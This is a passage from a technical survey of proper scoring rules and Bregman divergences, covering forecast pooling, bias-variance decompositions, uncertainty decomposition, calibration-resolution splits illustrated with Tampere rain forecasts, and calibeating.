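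Frigyik and colleagues extend the result to whole densities, if finitely many parameters describe the candidates and the forecaster may report their mean. Averaging densities is different from averaging their parameters. Suppose a number comes from a uniform distribution, either between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 2, with equal probability. The mean density is 0.75 up to 1 and 0.25 from 1 to 2. Averaging the upper limits instead gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.5. That forecast has an infinite log loss whenever the number exceeds 1.5, which happens with probability 1/8.

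### Which losses make the mean optimal

Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, proved a converse. Let F(x, u) be the penalty for forecasting u when the value is x. As Dytso and colleagues state the result, F must be a Bregman divergence with a strictly convex generator if:

- F is never negative, and F(x, x) = 0.
- Its second partial derivatives are continuous.
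- For every random X, the mean is the only forecast with the least average penalty.

A short argument for one variable shows why. Suppose X takes only two values, x₁ and x₂, on either side of its mean u. Since u is the best forecast, the slopes of F(x₁, u) and F(x₂, u) with respect to u must cancel when weighted by the two probabilities. The differences x₁ − u and x₂ − u cancel with the same weights. The slope divided by u − x is therefore the same for both values, and since the values were arbitrary, it depends only on u. Call it h(u). Then

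∂F/∂u = (u − x) h(u),

and integrating from u = x, where F is zero, gives the Bregman divergence whose generator has second derivative h.

The words "every random X" are essential. For a symmetric distribution, the mean also minimizes the average fourth power of the error. But if X is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the forecast that minimizes this average is about 0.32, while the mean is 0.1.

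This matters for point forecasts, which state a single number such as next month's sales. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a loss consistent for the mean if stating the mean always minimizes the expected loss. Under weak regularity conditions, such a loss must be a Bregman divergence D(y‖x) with convex φ, where x is the forecast and y is the outcome. Gneiting credits this result to Savage (1971).

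Many organizations use other losses. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual value. To show what can go wrong with such losses, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The statistician knows how the prices are generated and uses this knowledge to forecast the true mean each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

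| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to outcome | Error relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

Only squared error, the one Bregman loss in the table, ranks the statistician first. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean. Dividing the error by the outcome favours very low forecasts because prices are often close to zero. Dividing it by the forecast favours high ones. Like Patton, Gneiting recommends announcing the loss in advance. He also allows evaluators to ask instead for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a loss consistent with it.

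### The value of information

Now let the generator be −H, and let X be the probability that a forecaster will state after learning something new. Before learning it, the best forecast is the mean μ, with an expected loss of H(μ). Afterwards the expected loss is H(X), so the information is worth

H(μ) − E H(X)

on average. This is the Jensen gap again, and it can't be negative because H is concave.

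Suppose the chance of rain is equally likely to turn out to be 0.2 or 0.8. A forecaster who doesn't know which should say 0.5. Learning which chance is correct reduces the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09, and the expected log loss from 0.693 to 0.500, a gain of 0.193.

The formula also applies to a single decision. Alice takes her umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.4, so at 0.5 she would take it and expect to lose 1 unit. If she could first learn whether the probability was 0.2 or 0.8, she would leave the umbrella at home at 0.2 and take it at 0.8, with expected losses of 0.6 and 0.4. The information is therefore worth 0.5 units to her. It is worth nothing to someone with a threshold of 0.1, who would take the umbrella in either case.

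Learning whether it will rain would remove the whole Bayes risk, provided that a certain and correct forecast has zero loss. The Brier total of 0.25 is thus the sum of 0.09 from learning the probability and 0.16 from the chance that remains. Alamri and colleagues point out that two well-known formulas are special cases of this split. For the Brier loss, the split is the law of total variance, which divides a variance into a part between groups and a part within them. For log loss, the gain of 0.193 is the mutual information between the outcome and what the forecaster learned.

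### Two ways to pool forecasts

Suppose two forecasters give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and we trust them equally. One way to combine their forecasts pᵢ into a single forecast q is to choose the q that minimizes the average of D(pᵢ‖q). By the mean identity, this q is the arithmetic mean, 0.70, whatever the loss.

The alternative is to minimize the average of D(q‖pᵢ). Its gradient with respect to q is ∇φ(q) minus the average of the ∇φ(pᵢ), so the best q satisfies

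∇φ(q) = the average of the ∇φ(pᵢ).

We average the forecasts on the gradient scale and then convert back to a probability. For the Brier loss, the gradient is a linear function of the probability, so the result is again 0.70. For log loss, the gradient is the log-odds. The forecasts have odds of 9 and 1, so averaging their log-odds gives odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give a worst-case argument for the gradient average. They compare the pooled forecast's loss with the average loss of the two forecasters.

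| Report | Log loss if it rains | Log loss if dry | Gain if it rains | Gain if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two forecasters | 0.399 | 1.498 | – | – |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.043 | 0.294 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The report of 0.75 gains the same amount whether or not it rains, and no other report guarantees as much. The gain is the same because two of the lines from the proof of the regret formula are parallel: the tangent at the pooled forecast and the average of the two forecasters' tangents both have the average of the forecasters' slopes. Another report could guarantee as much only if its loss were no higher than that of 0.75 in both cases. Someone who believes 0.75 would then expect to do at least as well with that report, which is impossible under a strictly proper loss.

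The same arithmetic lets the forecasters collude. If both are paid by log loss and secretly agree to report 0.75, their combined loss falls by 0.223 regardless of the weather. Neyman and Roughgarden credit Chun and Shachter with this observation.

Their method also makes it easier to learn how much weight to give each forecaster. A proper loss is convex on its matched scale, and the pooled forecast is an average on that scale, so its loss is convex in the weights. If the loss is also bounded, an algorithm that adjusts the weights after each outcome can keep its total loss over T forecasts within order √T of the total loss from the best fixed weights in hindsight. With three or more outcomes, the average gradient may not correspond to any forecast, though it always does for the Brier, log and spherical losses. For other losses, Neyman and Roughgarden choose the forecast q that minimizes the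 average of D(q‖pᵢ).

The worst-case guarantee compares the report with the average forecaster, and it suits someone who has no opinion about which outcome is more likely. It is not evidence that the chance of rain is 0.75. Someone who believes the chance is 0.70 after hearing both forecasts should report 0.70, because the loss is proper. The plain mean is the right belief if exactly one forecaster knows the true probability and each is equally likely to be that one.

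Another advantage of the plain mean is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that event. Neyman and Roughgarden note that, with more than two outcomes, only weighted averages of the probabilities have this property and also preserve unanimous forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives rain, snow and dry weather probabilities of ½, ½ and 0, and another gives ⅓ to each. Under log loss, the gradient average is ½, ½ and 0, so the first forecaster's zero alone rules out dry weather. The gradient average for rain is 0.50 with these three outcomes, but 0.41 if the forecasters are asked only about "rain" and "no rain". The plain mean gives rain 0.417 in both cases, and gives dry weather ⅙.

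Averaging log-odds is better when new evidence arrives, because it gives the same result whether we update before or after pooling. Suppose a satellite image is three times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. Updating the rain forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which pool to 0.50 by either method. If we pool first and then update, averaging log-odds still gives 0.50, but the plain mean gives 0.44.

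Neither pool accounts for how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If rain has a prior probability of one half, and two forecasters each reach 0.8 from independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 0.94, but both pools give 0.8. A full Bayesian analysis would give the correct probability, but it requires knowing how the forecasters' information is related, which is rarely possible.

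### Bias and variance

A forecasting model trained on a different sample of past days would give a different forecast. Let Q be its random forecast, and let q* be the average of Q on the gradient scale, mapped back to a probability. By the argument about parallel lines, the average expected loss of Q exceeds the expected loss of q* by the same amount for every p. At p = q*, this amount is E D(q*‖Q), so

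E L(p, Q) = H(p) + D(p‖q*) + E D(q*‖Q).

The three terms are the noise, the bias and the variance. The "mean prediction" here is the gradient average, because the random forecast is the second argument of the divergence.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a model says 0.9 or 0.5, each half the time.

| Loss | Mean prediction | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
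| Log | 0.75 | 0.611 | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.729 |

The model is unbiased under the Brier loss but slightly biased under log loss. Replacing it with its mean prediction, as defined for each loss, would remove all of the variance. Under log loss, the arithmetic mean would do even better here because it equals the true probability.

The variance term doesn't depend on the truth, so one can compute it without knowing any outcomes. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that it is the Jensen gap of the conjugate φ*. For log loss, φ* is ln(1 + e^θ), where θ is the model's log-odds. They used this variance to identify images that a classifier was likely to get wrong. When the images were severely corrupted, discarding the roughly 7% with the highest variance restored the classifier's usual accuracy, while discarding those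 with the lowest classifier confidence required removing about 14%.

Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a split into noise, bias and variance clean if the three terms add up to the expected loss, the noise doesn't depend on the predictions, the variance doesn't depend on the outcomes, and the bias compares a central prediction with a central outcome. He proves that a continuous loss that is zero only for a perfect prediction can have a clean split only if it is a Bregman divergence after an invertible change of variables. Up to such a change, squared distance is the only symmetric loss with a clean split.

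Absolute error cannot be split cleanly into bias and variance, even in a simple case. If the prediction is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average absolute error is ½ for every target t between 0 and 1. The variance in a clean split does not depend on t, so the bias |t − q*| would have to be the same for all these targets, which is impossible. Heskes's theorem also rules out a clean split for the zero-one loss. Researchers had proposed several definitions of bias and variance for that loss, but the terms either did not sum to the expected loss or mixed bias with variance.

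The change of variables admits some measures that are not the regret of any proper loss, such as relative entropy with its arguments swapped. But a measure can have the right form and still not split cleanly. The squared Hellinger distance is the squared distance between square roots, so it splits cleanly for vectors of positive numbers, but not when the numbers must add up to 1, because averaging the square roots and squaring the results generally gives a total below 1.

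Heskes doubts how useful these splits are. The mean prediction may be impossible for any single model of the chosen type to make, a problem that Brown and Ali raised in 2024. Losses that resist outliers also seem to lie outside the family, so an analyst who prefers one probably has to do without a clean split.

### Separating kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often train several versions of a model and use their disagreement as a warning sign. With pᵢ now standing for the versions' forecasts and p̄ for their plain mean, the value-of-information formula gives

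H(p̄) = the average of D(pᵢ‖p̄) + the average of H(pᵢ).

For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 under log loss, this is 0.611 = 0.102 + 0.509. Since Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis, many researchers have called the first term on the right epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance.

Alamri and colleagues dispute these labels. The formula describes how far existing models disagree and has no term for learning, so it can't establish what more data would do. They argue that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as data, computing time or a more flexible model. In a simulation with known probabilities, a neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it both more uncertain and more accurate. A simple linear model stayed too uncertain however much data it had. Very small neural networks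 were also too uncertain, and enlarging them fixed this. An analyst who had only tried adding data would have wrongly attributed the excess uncertainty to chance.

Others defend the distinction. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues replied to similar criticism in 2026 that particular formulas are at fault, and that what counts as reducible always depends on the setting. The two sides seem to disagree less than their wording suggests, since both want researchers to specify what may change.

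Some other disagreements arise from the choice of loss. Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that moving every forecast by the same amount should leave the measured epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Log loss doesn't meet this requirement. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, moving them to between 0.3 and 0.7 reduces the measured uncertainty from 0.030 to 0.027. Alamri and colleagues prove that only quadratic generators meet the requirement, so anyone who accepts it has to use squared error.

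Disagreement also misses errors that all the models share. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, address this by applying the mean identity to the true probability. Let X be the true probability, as uncertain as the data leave it, let μ be its mean, and let q be the forecast that the model actually gives. The expected loss is then

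E H(X) + E D(X‖μ) + D(μ‖q).

If the chance of rain is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 and the model forecasts 0.6, the Brier loss splits into 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01. Wizgall and colleagues count the last two terms as epistemic. A model that is too simple can have little spread in its predictions and still be far from μ, and the last term measures that error. They also reject comparing the forecast with a single true probability, because a lucky guess would then count as having no epistemic uncertainty, even if the data could not have justified it.

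In a test of 17 methods on 13 datasets, the inputs were real but the outcomes were artificial, so every term could be computed. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible truths more closely than they tracked the full epistemic term, so they missed the models' bias. These results depend on the families of functions that generated the outcomes, and with real outcomes nobody knows the distribution of X.

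Alamri and colleagues measure error in the opposite direction, as D(p̄‖p), which is large when a model assigns substantial probability to nearly impossible outcomes. The experiments of Wizgall and colleagues can't show which direction is more useful, because they used squared error, which is the same in both directions.

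## Splitting an average score into calibration and resolution

Regret compares a forecast with the true probability p, which nobody can observe. When a forecaster has stated the same probability many times, we can use the past outcomes instead. If it rained on 40 of the 50 days for which she said 0.9, 0.8 estimates the average chance of rain on those days, and her forecast looks a little too high. Repeating this for every probability she has stated splits her average loss into three parts, one of which measures her calibration.

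### The three terms

Group N past forecasts by stated value. In group k, the forecaster said qₖ on nₖ days, and the event happened on a fraction fₖ of them. Each penalty depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so the group's average loss is

fₖ ℓ(1, qₖ) + (1 − fₖ) ℓ(0, qₖ) = L(fₖ, qₖ) = H(fₖ) + D(fₖ‖qₖ).

This is the usual formula for expected loss, with the observed frequency in place of p. Now average over the groups, giving group k the weight nₖ/N. The average of the fₖ is the overall frequency f̄. By the mean identity, the average of H(fₖ) is lower than H(f̄) by the average of D(fₖ‖f̄). So

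average loss = H(f̄) − average of D(fₖ‖f̄) + average of D(fₖ‖qₖ).

H(f̄) is the uncertainty, the average loss of someone who states the overall frequency every day. It depends on the weather, not the forecaster. The average of D(fₖ‖f̄) is the resolution, which is large when the groups have very different frequencies. The average of D(fₖ‖qₖ) is the miscalibration. Meteorologists usually call it "reliability", although a larger value means less reliable forecasts.

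Uncertainty minus resolution is the average of H(fₖ), known as the refinement score. It is the loss that would remain if the forecaster replaced each stated value with the frequency observed in its group.

Allan Murphy published the three-part split for the Brier loss in 1973. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* (Weijs, van Nooijen and van de Giesen, 2010) gave the version for log loss. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to every strictly proper loss and any finite number of outcomes. The derivation is the same with several outcomes, except that fₖ and qₖ are vectors.

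A forecaster needs both low miscalibration and high resolution. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 has zero miscalibration, zero resolution and a Brier loss of 0.25. Someone who forecasts 0 before every rainy day and 1 before every dry day has the highest possible resolution, 0.25, because her forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but her miscalibration and Brier loss are both 1.

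A forecaster with zero miscalibration can still have positive regret. If the chance of rain is 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the others, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated in the long run, but her average Brier regret is 0.09. The split can't reveal this regret, because the frequency of rain in a group reflects only the group's average chance of rain.

### One hundred days

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 on 50 days, of which 40 are rainy, and 0.3 on another 50, of which 10 are rainy. The frequency of rain is 0.8 in the first group, 0.2 in the second, and 0.5 overall.

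| Loss | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Log | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.035 | 0.535 |

Adding up the daily penalties gives the same totals. In the first group, the Brier loss is 0.01 on 40 days and 0.81 on 10 days, an average of 0.17. In the second, it is 0.49 on 10 days and 0.09 on 40 days, which also averages 0.17.

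Both stated values are 0.1 too high, and each group has a Brier miscalibration of 0.01. Under log loss, the group with forecasts of 0.9 has a miscalibration of 0.044, and the other group has 0.026. The weight of log loss is 11.1 at 0.9 and 4.8 at 0.3, so an excess of 0.1 adds more loss near certainty. A forecaster who can correct only one group would gain more from correcting the 0.9s under log loss, and would gain equally from correcting either under the Brier loss.

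If she had said 0.8 and 0.2 instead, her average Brier loss would have fallen to 0.16 and her average log loss to 0.500. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from days that she did not separate well enough, and relabelling her forecasts cannot remove it.

### Rain in Tampere

In *Probabilistic Forecasts*, Hughes and Topp (2015) apply the split to 346 daily forecasts for the Finnish city of Tampere and draw the split's terms as gaps between a convex curve and its tangents. According to the documentation of the *pop* datasets (2019), the Finnish Meteorological Institute made the forecasts in 2003, and a day counts as rainy if more than 0.2 mm falls. Eighty-one of the days were rainy. The last two columns give each category's share of the total miscalibration.

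| Stated probability | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Share, Brier | Share, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46 | 1 | 0.02 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 1 | 0.02 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 59 | 5 | 0.08 | 9% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 5 | 0.12 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 19 | 4 | 0.21 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 8 | 0.36 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 22 | 6 | 0.27 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 34 | 16 | 0.47 | 21% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 5% | 5% |
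| 0.9 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 11 | 0.85 | 2% | 4% |

It rained less often than stated in all eleven categories. The average forecast was 0.37, while it rained on 23% of days. From the sums that Hughes and Topp report, the Brier loss splits into

0.179 − 0.060 + 0.025 = 0.144,

and the log loss into

0.544 − 0.168 + 0.071 = 0.447.

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 account for almost half of the Brier miscalibration, although the institute gave them on only 56 days. Forecasts of 0.1 matter three times as much under log loss as under Brier loss. It rained after only one of those 55 forecasts, so the stated probability was more than five times the observed frequency.

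CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, published the Brier split for the same city's forecasts one and two days ahead.

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | 0.179 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.144 |
| 48 hours ahead | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.178 |

The longer-range forecasts have a higher loss mainly because their resolution is lower, which the total scores alone would not show. Their miscalibration is almost the same, suggesting that the forecasters tended to overstate the chance of rain similarly at both ranges.

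### Small groups

The split is exact for the observed frequencies, but these are only estimates of the underlying probabilities. Suppose every day in group k has the same chance of rain, pₖ. The observed frequency fₖ is then a random point with mean pₖ, and the mean identity gives

E D(fₖ‖qₖ) = D(pₖ‖qₖ) + E D(fₖ‖pₖ).

The last term is never negative. Estimated miscalibration is therefore too high on average, whichever proper loss we use.

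If days are independent, the excess for the Brier loss is the variance of the frequency, pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ. The group has weight nₖ/N in the average, so the group adds pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N to the total regardless of its size. For log loss, the quadratic approximation implies that each group adds about 1/(2N). The bias therefore grows with the number of groups.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued the same 346 forecasts as the Finnish institute would show an average miscalibration of about 0.005 under the Brier score and about 0.016 under the log score. The actual values were 0.025 and 0.071, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the miscalibration in Tampere. However, spells of wet or dry weather would make the frequencies noisier than this calculation assumes.

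Resolution is also too high on average, by nearly the same amount. The average loss doesn't depend on how we group the days, so noise must add as much to resolution as it does to miscalibration. In the extreme case where a forecaster never states the same number twice, every group contains one day and has a frequency of 0 or 1. Under the Brier loss or log loss, H is zero at both values, so the entire average loss counts as miscalibration, even if every forecast was the true probability.

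### Choosing the bins

When forecasts rarely repeat, evaluators usually put nearby values in the same bin. This reduces noise but can hide errors. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.6 and on 70% of those with a forecast of 0.8. Each group has a Brier miscalibration of 0.01. If the two groups are equally large and we merge them, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.7, so the measured miscalibration is 0.

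Merging different forecasts into one bin also makes the split inexact, because days in the same bin no longer share the same two penalties. Foster and Hart (2026) bound the error in *Proper Calibeating*. Suppose the vector of penalties is M-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most M times the change in the forecast. If every forecast lies within δ of its bin's centre, the split is off by at most 2Mδ.

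The choice of bins is easiest to see in a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency in each bin against the forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting, warns that these diagrams need a fairly large dataset and that the number of bins should depend on the size of the dataset.

Isotonic regression forms the groups from the data, assuming only that a higher forecast does not mean a lower chance of rain. The method goes through the stated values in increasing order, merging any group that has a lower frequency of rain than the one before it into that earlier group and using their joint frequency. It repeats this until no frequency is lower than the one before it. In Tampere this merges the forecasts of 0.05 and 0.1, which together had 2 rainy days in 101, and the forecasts of 0.5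 and 0.6, which had 14 in 44.

The estimated miscalibration is now the average loss of the original forecasts minus the average loss of these merged frequencies. It can't be negative, because the merged frequencies have the lowest average loss of any relabelling that doesn't reverse the forecasts' order. The same merged frequencies are optimal for every proper loss, because a proper loss is an average over decision thresholds, and at each threshold they split the forecasts into "act" and "don't act" at the best point.

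Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan proposed this version of the split in 2021. For Tampere, it changes the Brier resolution and miscalibration by less than 0.0003. It helps more when there are hundreds of distinct forecasts, because it removes the need to choose bins, a choice that can change the answer. It still has the upward bias, because it fits the frequencies to the same outcomes it uses to judge the forecasts.

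One can avoid that bias by using separate data. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, do this for a related problem, in which a method outputs a set of possible answers that is meant to contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. To test whether this rate holds for all kinds of cases, they train a classifier to predict whether the set will contain the right answer, and measure how much lower its loss is than the loss from always predicting 90%. They score the classifier only on cases that were not used to train it. No classifier can have a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, so the expected improvement is at most the true average divergence.

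The same reasoning applies to rain forecasts. One can learn a correction from some of the days, apply it to the others, and measure how much the average loss falls. On average, this drop understates the miscalibration, while grouping the forecasts by stated value overstates it.

### Infinite terms

Another problem with log loss is that it becomes infinite when a forecast of 0 or 1 is wrong. In the Tampere data, it rained once after a forecast of 0 and stayed dry twice after a forecast of 1. Hughes and Topp evidently moved the extreme forecasts inwards, which keeps the log loss finite. They list the end categories as 0.05 and 0.95, whereas 2007 slides from ECMWF, the European weather centre, show the same numbers of days in categories running from 0 to 1.

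The log miscalibration depends on how far one moves the forecasts. It is 0.071 with replacement values of 0.05 and 0.95, 0.079 with 0.01 and 0.99, and 0.097 with 0.001 and 0.999. The Brier miscalibration is 0.025 whether or not one changes the forecasts. An analyst who reports a log score for forecasts like these should therefore also state the replacement values.

### Calibration under every bounded loss

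A forecaster whose stated values exactly match the observed frequencies has no miscalibration under any proper loss, because D(f‖f) is always zero. Real forecasts match only approximately, and an error that is small under one loss might be large under another.

Foster and Hart show how far this can go. Write ℓ(q) for the vector of penalties that a forecast q would receive under each outcome, and suppose that no two such vectors are more than M apart. Someone who believes q does best to report q, so ⟨q, ℓ(q) − ℓ(f)⟩ ≤ 0. Therefore

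D(f‖q) = ⟨f, ℓ(q) − ℓ(f)⟩ ≤ ⟨f − q, ℓ(q) − ℓ(f)⟩ ≤ M‖f − q‖.

Let K be the average of ‖fₖ − qₖ‖², which is the miscalibration under Brier's original score. An average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance, so

miscalibration under the chosen loss ≤ M√K.

As K approaches zero, miscalibration under every bounded proper loss does too. If the loss is M-Lipschitz, the bound improves to MK.

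The square root is unavoidable for losses with jumps. Suppose a forecaster always says just under 0.5 and it rains on 60% of days. K is about 0.02. Under zero-one loss, her forecast counts as a prediction of no rain, which is wrong 60% of the time, while a prediction of rain would be wrong 40% of the time. Her miscalibration under this loss is the difference, 0.2, which equals the bound because M is √2. The result doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded. A forecast of 0 for something that happens 1% of the time has a K of 0.0002 but infinite miscalibration under log loss.

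A forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated even when an opponent chooses the outcomes to make her fail. If she uses a deterministic rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever she says less than 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that she can make her miscalibration approach zero on every sequence of outcomes by choosing each forecast partly at random, so that the opponent knows her method but not her next forecast. Foster and Hart's bound means that procedures of this kind, designed for squared error, already work for every bounded proper loss.

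### What miscalibration costs a decision-maker

The most common measure of miscalibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, the average of |fₖ − qₖ|. Hu and Wu (2024) argue in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that it often exaggerates the harm of miscalibration. In their example, a forecaster says 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.6, so the expected calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing from the miscalibration, since the correct probabilities would lead to the same choices.

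Hu and Wu therefore define the calibration decision loss as the largest amount by which a user's average payoff would have improved if each forecast had equaled its group's frequency. The maximum is taken over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of options.

For the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, some users do lose almost 0.2 points a day. Suppose a user loses 1 point by going out unprotected on a rainy day, 1 point by wearing full rain gear on a dry day, and 0.39 points by carrying a small umbrella on any day. At both forecasts the umbrella looks best, with an expected loss of 0.39 against 0.40 for the next best option. But the true frequencies of rain are 0.2 and 0.8, so the user would lose an average of only 0.20 by going unprotected when the forecast is 0.4 and wearing full gear when it is 0.6. Trusting the forecasts therefore adds 0.19 points a day to the user's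 average loss.

The two measures differ more when the errors are spread over many forecast values. Suppose a forecaster uses 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 equally often, and at each value it rains 5 percentage points more often than she says. The expected calibration error is 0.05. But any one threshold lies between forecast and frequency on at most a tenth of the days. The wrong choice on those days adds at most 0.05, so the average over all days is at most 0.005. The total weight of a loss is the sum of its two largest penalties, so it is at most 2 if the penalties lie between 0 and 1. The calibration decision loss is therefore at most 0.01.

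Hu and Wu show that the decision loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. The decision loss is therefore zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

They also give a randomized forecasting method whose expected decision loss after T days is of order (log T)/√T against any opponent. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee an expected calibration error that shrinks faster than T^(−0.472). In the long run, forecasters can therefore reduce the harm that miscalibration does to users faster than they can reduce calibration error by the usual measure. But if one ignores constant factors, (log T)/√T becomes smaller than T^(−0.472) only when T is about 10⁸¹.

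### Calibeating

A forecaster can be calibrated and still know nothing about tomorrow's outcome. In 2023, Foster and Hart introduced a more demanding goal called calibeating. A second forecaster hears the first one's forecast each day before stating her own. She calibeats him if her average loss is eventually no higher than his refinement score, which is his average loss minus his miscalibration. She thus keeps the benefit of his resolution and removes his miscalibration, and she must do this day by day, without knowing the final frequencies.

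The simplest way to recalibrate a forecaster's probabilities of rain is to replace each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days when he gave the same forecast. If he says 0.9 and it has rained on 12 of the 15 previous days when he said that, the recalibrated forecast is 0.8.

Learning the frequencies has a price. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the running frequencies within one group. Foster and Hart prove that over n days her total loss exceeds that of the group's final frequency by exactly

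1 × D(f₁‖f₀) + 2 × D(f₂‖f₁) + … + n × D(fₙ‖fₙ₋₁),

where f₀ is her first forecast. The running frequency moves by at most 1/j on day j, so under the Brier loss the jth term is at most 1/j and the sum is at most 1 + ln n. Her average excess therefore goes to zero in whatever order the rainy days come.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8 when the forecaster from the 100-day example says 0.9, and 0.2 when he says 0.3. The second forecaster copies him the first time he uses each number. Over 100 days her expected Brier loss is 0.1745 a day, which is worse than his 0.17. Her average falls below his only after about 160 days, so correcting a small miscalibration can take longer than many forecasting records last. Over 1,000 days her average is 0.162, close to the target of 0.16.

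### One method for many losses

Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, show that the total miscalibration of a group is, in online learning terms, the first forecaster's cumulative regret against the best constant forecast for that group in hindsight. The second forecaster can therefore calibeat by using any method with low cumulative regret and running a separate copy for each number she hears.

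Running frequencies don't work for log loss. If the first day in a group is dry, she says 0 the next time, and her loss is infinite if it rains. Fichtl and colleagues instead start each group with one imaginary occurrence of every outcome. After t days on which outcome j has occurred cⱼ times, the forecast for it is

(cⱼ + 1)/(t + m),

where m is the number of outcomes. After one dry day, the forecast for rain is ⅓. The method doesn't depend on the loss, because the average of the real and imaginary outcomes minimizes the total of any proper loss over them.

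They analyse a family of losses that runs from log loss to the Brier loss. For 1 < α ≤ 2, the penalty is

ℓ(y, q) = (1 − α q_y^(α−1))/(α − 1) + Σ qⱼ^α.

With α = 2 this is Brier's original score, and as α falls to 1 it approaches log loss. For the whole family, the forecasts above have a cumulative regret of at most order

m + m^(2−α) log T.

The part of the regret that grows with T is m log T for log loss, which is the best possible rate, and log T for the Brier loss, regardless of the number of outcomes. Earlier work on these losses, suitably rescaled, had a factor of m² and left out log loss. Fichtl and colleagues suspect that the separate m comes from their proof rather than the method, since it is unnecessary for the Brier loss. The same forecasts also have regret of order m + log T under any Lipschitz loss, up to a factor that depends on how steep the loss is.

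If the first forecaster hardly ever repeats a forecast, the second must group his forecasts into bins. Fichtl and colleagues make the bins narrower near zero, where a small change in the forecast matters most under log loss. Over T days with m possible outcomes, the second forecaster's total shortfall from the target is of order T^(m/(m+1)) log T. Per day, this is (log T)/T^(1/3) for a yes-or-no event and (log T)/T^(1/6) for five outcomes. The guarantee therefore improves much more slowly than it does with a few repeated forecasts.

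### Calibeating under one loss only

Calibration under squared error carries over to every bounded proper loss, but Foster and Hart prove that calibeating does not. Their counterexample uses ten days, five of them rainy. Forecaster B forecasts a 0.2 chance of rain on five days, one of which is rainy, and 0.8 on the other five, four of which are rainy. Forecaster C forecasts 0.5 on six days, three of which are rainy, and is certain and right on the other four. Both are perfectly calibrated, so each forecaster's loss equals their refinement score.

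| Average loss | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1600 | 0.1500 |
| Spherical | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |
| Zero-one | 0.2 | 0.3 |

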